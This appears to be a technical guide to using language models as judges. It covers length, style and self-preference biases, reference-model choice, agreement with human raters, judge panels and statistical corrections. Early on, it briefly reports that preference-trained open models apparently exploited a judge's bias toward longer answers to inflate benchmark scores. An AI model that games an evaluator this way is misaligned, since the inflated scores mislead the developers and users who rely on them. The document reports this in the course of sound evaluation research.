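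With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the gain was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). Several open models trained on preferences fell in the ranking, including one based on Mistral that fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

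Longer answers are sometimes better. If a model's answers are longer because they cover more of the question, the length term captures part of the benefit of the extra content, and the corrected win rate is too low. Soumik's data include 25 pairs in which one answer is complete and the other is cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually preferred the complete answer, with Llama choosing it 88% of the time, so part of their preference for length is justified. Dubois and colleagues call equal length a simplifying assumption, and they tested the correction only on fairly simple English prompts. The higher correlation suggests that the correction removed more bias than quality on those prompts, but the reverse may be true for tasks such as writing detailed reports.

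The regression works with any judge's verdicts, including those of an open-weight model. A simpler method averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the reference and one for prompts where it is shorter. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, but it becomes unstable when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the reference. Neither correction makes a benchmark safe from manipulation, since judges have given inflated scores to answers with no useful content.

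### Style and formatting

Soumik also wrote the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, the notation that chat services turn into headings, lists and bold text. Each version was shown both first and second. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik calls style the largest bias overall, but for Llama, the only open-weight judge in the study, length bias was about as large.

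A preference for formatted text would not be a bias if people find such text easier to read, so two annotators compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that the judges overvalue formatting, though the sample is too small to show by how much.

Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Converting both answers to the same format before judging is a more direct remedy. This helps developers compare content, but it hides differences in how well the models lay out a table or a set of instructions. Developers can also add a formatting term to the AlpacaEval regression and set it to zero, but this can also remove something that readers value.

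### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of related models. A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguished between the two explanations using math, knowledge and coding questions with known answers. Eleven open-weight judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

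One test of self-preference used questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

That second figure can also mislead. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize a right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

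favoritism = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

In both cases, the judge compares a wrong answer with the same correct answer. If it picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time and another model's 55% of the time, only five percentage points are favoritism. The table gives results for six of the open-weight judges. The first column of figures shows how often they chose their own wrong answers on MMLU, and the others show favoritism in percentage points.

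| Judge | Chose own wrong answer, MMLU | Favoritism, MMLU | Favoritism, math | Favoritism, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 | −4.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 | −3.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | −5.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

Across all the tests, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. The remaining self-preference was far from zero for some judges, and on MMLU it rose steadily with model size among the Qwen models. Some of these figures come from small samples because strong judges make few mistakes. For example, the math result for Qwen2.5 72B is based on 20 questions.

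Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so Roytburg and colleagues followed *Beyond the Surface* (2025) in taking the majority vote of three uninvolved models as the truth. On AlpacaEval, favoritism was 6.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B, which had shown none on the questions with known answers. These figures are less certain because the three models may have biases of their own. *Play Favorites* (2025), which uses a different statistical method, found that Llama 3 8B underrates its own answers, while the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrate theirs.

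Having a judge reason before its verdict does not reliably reduce favoritism toward its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues saw mixed results with the control in place, and favoritism tended to increase in Qwen judges. Leaving the models' names out of the prompt is an easy precaution, because labels naming an answer's author can bias a judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports this effect from a study of ten judges, five of them open-weight.

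### Judges and candidates from the same family

Developers of open-weight models often build on another company's model, and may then choose a larger model from the same family as the judge. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from their own family even when they never see their own answers. They compared how often different judges preferred the same candidate, because comparing one judge's preferences across candidates mixes bias with answer quality. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers 16 points more often than those of other families, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's, mainly because Qwen was the strongest of the four families and Yi the weakest. The table shows how often each family's answers won, averaged over both answer orders, with reversals counted as half a win.

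| Candidate | Win rate with a judge from its own family | Mean win rate with the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average advantage is 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers two human raters preferred. Swapping the order of the answers does not remove it, since the figures already include both orders. Swapping may even hide some of it, because each reversed verdict counts as a tie.

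Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is more predictable to them. On average, they gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since good answers may also be easier to predict. A developer who runs an open-weight judge can at least record these probabilities, and a large gap is a warning sign of this bias.

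An advantage of six or seven points can decide a comparison between a Qwen-based model and a reference from another family. It should matter less between two versions of the same Qwen-based model, because both benefit, unless training has moved one of them further from Qwen's usual style. Training a model on the judge's output can also give it an advantage, even if the two models come from different families.

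The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to either candidate. A developer who can't do that can combine judges from several model families, though this helps only with errors the judges don't share. Another option is to estimate the bias from a small set of human labels and correct for it. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs.

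### Circular preferences and the choice of reference model

Comparing every model with a single reference model reduces the number of verdicts needed. It works only if preferences are mostly transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to the reference and the reference to B also prefers A to B. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this on AlpacaEval with groups of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%.

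Position bias partly explains circular verdicts, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But GPT-4 Turbo also gave some circular verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. A judge may value accuracy in one comparison and clarity in the next, which can produce a cycle without any random error.

Averaged over all prompts and both orders, the win rates among 20 models contained no complete cycles but were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus on 68% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus on 68%, but it won on 72%. Such differences are enough to reorder closely matched models. When each of the 20 models served as the reference in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

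With a single reference model, length control raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.814 to 0.950. Xu and colleagues kept length control but compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, which raised the correlation to 0.964. The Arena ranking in this test included its own adjustment for style, which may have favored length control. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 sets of comparisons if it is compared with every other model. A tournament that chooses each opponent according to earlier results takes about five and gave nearly the same rankings.

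If a developer uses a single reference model, a middling one is the best choice. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tested 22 reference models with five open-weight judges on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the reference, the resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking from comparing all pairs of models. Tau was 0.818 when the reference was the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, and 0.827 when it was the weak Llama 4 Maverick.

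Fewer prompts separate two models when the reference is strong, and o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On average, two models got different verdicts on 45% of prompts with o3 as the reference, compared with 61% with o3-mini, the most informative reference. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a developer needs about 617 such prompts. That requires a benchmark of about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the reference or 1,010 with o3-mini, both more than Arena-Hard v2.0 contains.

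The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, tau with the human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best reference than with the worst. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs. A model of middling strength in one group may be far too strong for another. o3-mini was a suitable reference for these 22 models, but its answers were too strong for the weakest small models in JudgeArena's case study. A developer comparing small models needs a weaker reference, and can often use the previous version of their own model. With two or three candidates, comparing all pairs requires no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside reference. For larger groups, a trial with ten prompts and at least three models was enough to identify the least informative references.

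## Agreement with human raters, for single judges and panels

A developer who replaces human raters with a judge needs evidence that the judge's verdicts match the raters'. Measuring the judge's consistency or its ranking of models isn't enough, because a judge can repeat its own scores reliably and still disagree with the raters, or rank models correctly and still misjudge many individual answers.

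### Self-consistency

Self-consistency is how often a judge gives the same score when it reads the same answer again. Measuring it requires no raters, but a program that gave every answer 50 out of 100 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small open-weight judges on 100 questions about facts, math, reasoning, writing and following instructions. A language model wrote three answers to each question, and nine raters scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

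| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the raters' average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score above the raters', in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was the more consistent judge but made larger errors. Part of its error was a constant overestimate, which wouldn't matter when comparing two models. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct this but leave the low correlation with the human raters unchanged. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with the raters, so a developer without human scores might have taken the judges' agreement as evidence that they were accurate.

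The raters agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human scores can't explain the judges' poor results. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than anything a developer would release today, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. The study therefore doesn't show how well these judges would score fluent answers from a modern model. Both judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678, and badly on writing, with 0.156 and 0.132. Each category has only 60 answers, so the true correlations for writing could be zero.

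The prompt can also cause low agreement. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 9B score the toxicity of a shop chatbot's replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters and for scores on a scale. With a short rubric, alpha was −0.398, because the judge gave mostly the worst scores where raters gave mostly the best. Alpha rose to 0.757 when the judge used the same longer guidelines as the raters. The longer guidelines had mixed effects on agreement for the other two qualities tested, so a developer has to measure agreement for each combination of judge, prompt and criterion.

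### Single verdicts and rankings

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank models correctly if its mistakes don't favor any model. Suppose human raters compare models A, B and C with a reference model on 1,000 prompts each, and prefer A on 700, B on 500 and C on 400. A judge that gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random turns some wins into losses and some losses into wins. On average, it gives A 580 wins, B 500 and C 460, which is the same order as the raters', although 900 of its 3,000 verdicts are wrong.

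Suppose another judge makes only 240 mistakes, but each turns a loss for C into a win. It gives A 700 wins, C 640 and B 500, so it wrongly ranks C above B. This judge agrees with the raters on 92% of comparisons, compared with 70% for the judge that gets the ranking right.

In JudgeArena's comparison, most judges had rank correlations of about 0.7 with human votes, even though their kappas were 0.17 or less. That may be good enough for a rough leaderboard, but not for a developer who wants a judge to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, because each verdict is then used on its own.

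### How human disagreement limits agreement

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with one another, just by following the majority. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a judge that picks A will agree with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach. Two randomly chosen raters will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

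If every comparison split people 70 to 30, a judge that sided with the majority on 80% of comparisons would agree with individual raters 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, while two raters would agree with each other 58% of the time. It's fair to call this judge better than a single rater, who departs from the majority 30% of the time. But a developer can make up for one rater's odd opinions by asking more people, whereas asking a self-consistent judge again just produces the same mistakes.

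### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to use, which an agreement figure such as 62% doesn't show. The test compares the judge with each rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard.

1. At least three raters label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items.
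2. The developer sets one rater aside. For each item, a program calculates the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the rater set aside.
3. The program calculates ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and ρ_rater, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Items where they are level count toward both.
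4. A t-test checks whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_rater − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the cost of hiring people. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for every rater and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose the judge does better than a rater on 15 of 100 items, the rater does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_rater is 0.85. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the rater is an expert, the difference is 2.5 standard errors below the margin of 0.2, so the judge wins. If the rater is a crowd worker, the difference is less than one standard error below the margin of 0.1, so the judge doesn't win. The same results can therefore justify replacing an expensive rater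 but not a cheap one. A judge that wins may still be worse than an expert, but any loss is probably smaller than the developer has agreed to accept.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, passed only on simpler labeling tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews. No model passed on the tenth dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the argument that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. With a plain prompt, none of the six models, including GPT-4o, won against any of the three MT-Bench raters. The sample was small, with 120 comparisons and only about two raters for each, so a rater was often judged against only one other person. Inconsistent raters make it harder for any judge to pass, so a failure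 can reflect unclear guidelines or differences in taste as well as a bad judge.

The test needs the same raters to label many of the same items, but crowd workers often label only a few each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each item, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats the process 300 times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the raters' alpha). For example, if the raters' alpha is 0.30, it must fall by less than 0.07.

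About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every kind of data. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and the best open-weight judge, Gemma 3 12B, passed on 8 of 17. The open-weight models had at most about 14 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the largest ones would do.

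One of the datasets, a set of labeled photographs, has known correct answers, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average rater passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when raters barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, many of them images, video or speech, fell below that threshold. A judge is also more likely to pass if it agrees with the majority. In a simulation with two groups of raters who held different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually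 passed, so a pass doesn't show that the judge represents everyone.

### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Developers often take agreement among several judges as evidence that the judges are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* with 42 judges, 15 of them general models and 27 of them versions adapted to the task. The judges scored answers in Indian languages from two benchmarks. One covers health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, with three independent raters for each of 1,182 answers. The other contains medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

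A judge's scores will correlate better with the average of three raters' scores than with any one rater's, because the average is less noisy. On a criterion called task quality, the judges' correlation was 0.519 with the average of three raters and 0.418 with one rater at a time. Two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.474, so the judges agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with each other.

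The researchers therefore used a matched reference. They set one rater aside and compared both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two. They expressed the results as angles, using the arccosine of the correlation, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. A correlation of 1 is 0°, 0.5 is 60° and 0 is 90°. The table gives the results for five judges on the first benchmark. The correlations are between pairs of judges or raters, and the angles use the matched reference.

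| Criterion | Judge–judge | Judge–rater | Rater–rater | Judge's angle | Rater's angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 75.4° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 73.1° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 60.7° | 56.4° |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with one another as closely as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high as people's agreement with one another. On hallucinations, the figure was 66%. The judges evidently shared a view of what makes an answer good that differed from the raters' view. Agreement was much better on task quality, which measures whether an answer meets verifiable requirements. The figure there was 88%, and the best judge did slightly better than the average rater. Task quality was the only criterion of this kind, but the pattern held in health, finance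 and everyday life.

The gap between judge–judge and judge–rater agreement varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. On the medical questions, judges picking the better of two answers had a kappa of 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with the human raters. That benchmark pools its raters, so no one can tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement among them.

The researchers also adapted three open-weight models, of 24 to 32 billion parameters, to the medical questions. They tried examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on human labels and training on human preferences. The judges' scores varied about a third as much as people's before training, and slightly more than people's after fine-tuning. But the angle between their scores and the human scores stayed between 87° and 88°, and the average correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Training mostly amplified or reshuffled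 the judges' existing preferences, and at most 3.5% of the change in their scores was in the direction of the human scores.

The best result came from putting human-rated examples in the prompt of Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.184, compared with 0.123 for the commercial GPT-5.5. That is still very low, and Sarvam-M was the only model tested with this method.

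### Panels and shared errors

A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts a program combines, usually by majority vote for pairwise comparisons, while scores can be averaged. The idea behind majority voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785: if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right.

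Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of comparisons, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right on 78.4% of comparisons. With nine such judges, it would be right on 90%.

Now suppose that 20% of comparisons contain something that misleads every judge, such as a long, confident answer with a false claim. On the rest, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right on 70% overall. A majority of three is now right on 77% and a majority of nine on 80%, and no larger panel can do better. Averaging scores has the same limit, since it cancels errors that differ between judges but keeps those they share.

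Even when judges' errors are independent, weak judges can make a panel less accurate than its best member. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The developer would do better to use the strong judge alone, but identifying that judge takes human labels.

Judging with panels became popular after a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, who combined several smaller models from different families. Their panel beat single large judges across six datasets. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the comparison was with the average individual judge, which is much easier for a panel to beat than the best one.

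Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, on four tasks. Three of the tasks involve reasoning about short texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item in those tasks has labels from 100 people, and the majority label counts as correct. The fourth task uses pairs of answers from RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in percent and the accuracy that a simulation predicted for independent judges with the same error rates.

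| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | If errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

The last column estimates how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

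effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On MNLI, the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, three judges would give 1.68 and an unlimited number would give 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Human labels gave roughly twice as many effective votes, though they were not fully independent either, since hard items mislead people too.

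A panel is still a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points higher than the average judge, which was right on 67.5% of the items. The best judge also varied by task (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI), and Kohli could identify it only because the correct labels were available. About three judges will provide most of the benefit.

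Developers commonly try to make panels more independent by mixing model families. *Designing Open-Weight Judge Panels for Text Evaluation*, a blog post about a project in progress, recommends judges from different families, none of them related to the models under test. Excluding related judges helps to avoid favoritism, but mixing families may add less independence than expected. In Kohli's panel, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs of judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, but the methods that worked reliably closed no more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

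All four of Kohli's tasks have a fixed set of possible answers, so the results might differ for scores on open-ended writing. Mukherjee and colleagues found a clearer benefit from averaging such scores. On task quality, the average of two judges was closer to the matched reference than a single rater was. On linguistic acceptability, going from one judge to five reduced the angle from 75.4° to 67.6°, but the researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would only reduce it to 66.5°, still above the single rater's 64.4°. On hallucinations, the estimated limit was 64.6°, less than a degree above the single rater's angle. A large panel may come close to one rater on subjective criteria, though that is a modest standard for a panel.

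### Unanimous committees

Accepting a bad answer is sometimes worse than rejecting a good one, but a majority vote gives both mistakes equal weight. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had committees of open-weight models check SQL database queries, and accepted a query only if every member called it correct. They formed every possible committee from the six models, out of 15, that were best at writing such queries. To determine which of the 492 queries were correct, they ran each one on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written query.

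Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, all three would accept only 0.6³ = 22% of them. Committees of two or three improved only slightly on single judges, as would be expected if their members tended to miss the same faults. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones, because each added member could veto a query.

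The choice of members mattered as well as their number. Committees that included OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models were often among the best. The weaker models judged their own queries poorly, and CodeLlama 34B was no better than chance at telling its correct queries from its wrong ones. A developer who always uses the same model to write queries should test a committee on that model's output, since the best committee overall may not be the best for that model.

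### Ranking models with no human labels

Some methods use no human labels and have models evaluate one another. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model answers every question. Each model then receives all the answers, including its own, in random order and without model names, and ranks them from best to worst. A program can combine the rankings into one. Hiding the names does not stop judges from favoring their own model family.

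Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with Mistral 7B as the evaluator. Across 85 subject areas, the larger models received higher scores on average. This is encouraging because the evaluator was far smaller than two of the three models it scored, but those models differed in size by a factor of at least five, and telling apart two versions of one model would be much harder.

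A further problem is that some judges are much better than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a weight γ_k:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k × (s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The higher a judge's weight, the more likely it is to prefer the stronger model, and a judge with a weight near zero chooses almost at random. In one experiment, the open-weight Qwen3-235B had a weight of 2.84 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had a weight of 0.05. If A is stronger than B by 0.5, the formula gives Qwen an 81% chance of preferring A and the Llama model a 51% chance.

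The program estimates the strengths and weights together, choosing the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. A judge whose verdicts fit the emerging ranking gets a higher weight and therefore more influence on the ranking.

Xu and colleagues had ten judges compare answers from 20 models on Chatbot Arena and checked the rankings against human votes. The Spearman correlation was 0.9955 with weights and 0.9699 without. Three separate swaps between neighboring models would produce a correlation of 0.9955. The weights moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though the intervals for the top three models overlap almost completely. The 20 models date from 2023 and range from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so most of the ranking was easy to get right.

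The method assumes that judges make mistakes independently of one another once the strengths and weights are known. Kohli's results suggest that this is often false. Suppose seven of ten judges favor long answers. The program will rank wordy models too high, give those seven judges high weights because they fit that ranking, and give low weights to the three that disagree, even if those three are closer to what people prefer. Xu and colleagues list correlated errors as a problem for future work and warn that a judge's weight measures how sharply the judge follows the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct.

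## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

Human labels can reveal an error that several judges share, which comparing the judges with one another can't do. If raters label a few hundred of the answers a judge has scored, called a calibration set, a developer can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct a score based on thousands of its verdicts. This correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it moves the judge's score toward the raters' view, including any mistakes in it.

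### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a judge either accepts or rejects each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. For win rates, a "good" answer is one that raters prefer to the reference model's answer.

The judge accepts some good answers and lets some bad ones through. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's expected raw score is

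raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a model a raw score of 0.60, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 450 of the 500 good ones and 150 of the 500 bad ones, which is 600 in total.

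Suppose the judge is more lenient with a second model, perhaps because of self-preference, and its specificity there is only 0.6. The second model's raw score is 0.64, but its corrected score is (0.64 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.48. The second model is therefore four points ahead on raw scores but two points behind after correction.

A judge distorts scores even when its error rates are the same for every model. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw score is too high for any model whose true score is below 0.75 and too low for any model above that. The ranking stays the same, but a true gap of ten points shrinks to six.

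### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score is uncertain for three reasons: the judge has scored only a sample of answers, and the developer has estimated both the specificity and the sensitivity from limited labels. If the judge scores n answers, and the calibration set has m₀ bad answers and m₁ good ones, the variance is approximately

[raw × (1 − raw) / n + (1 − θ)² × spec × (1 − spec) / m₀ + θ² × sens × (1 − sens) / m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

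More verdicts from the judge reduce only the first term. The denominator magnifies all three, and it approaches zero as the judge approaches guessing.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels, half of them for good answers, are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. That example is unusually favorable because the correction turns the raw score of 0.3 into 0, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even so, their formula gives a width of about 0.13. For the model with a raw score of 0.60, 200 labels give a width of about 0.18, so its true score could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59. Showing that 0.50 is better than 0.48 would take roughly 11,000 labels for each model.

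In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel. The researchers also estimated six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena data, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction brought the average error close to zero for every model, with intervals 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

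A developer can narrow the interval somewhat by choosing which answers people label. When few answers are good, the judge's specificity matters most. With a raw score of 0.3 and the same judge, the calibration set should have about four bad answers for every good one under Lee and colleagues' rule. To build such a set, the developer needs some way of finding good and bad answers in advance, such as an older labeled dataset.

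The Rogan–Gladen correction can also be worse than ignoring the judge and having people label a random sample of the model's answers. The share they label good is an unbiased estimate of the true score. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat this estimate, even at a true score of 0.5, where the correction does best. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

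### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. Instead, it measures the judge's average error on the labeled answers and subtracts it from the judge's score on the rest:

estimate = judge's mean on unlabeled answers + (human mean − judge's mean on labeled answers)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 5,000 unlabeled answers. On 200 labeled answers, it accepts 62% and people accept 51%. The judge's rate is 11 points too high on the labeled answers, so the estimate of the share people would accept among the unlabeled ones is 60 − 11 = 49%.

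A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. The tuned version therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on unlabeled answers − judge's mean on labeled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When there are many unlabeled answers, the best λ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a true score of 0.5, the best λ is 0.15 / 0.24, or about 0.63. The estimate in the example becomes 51 + 0.63 × (60 − 62), or about 49.7%.

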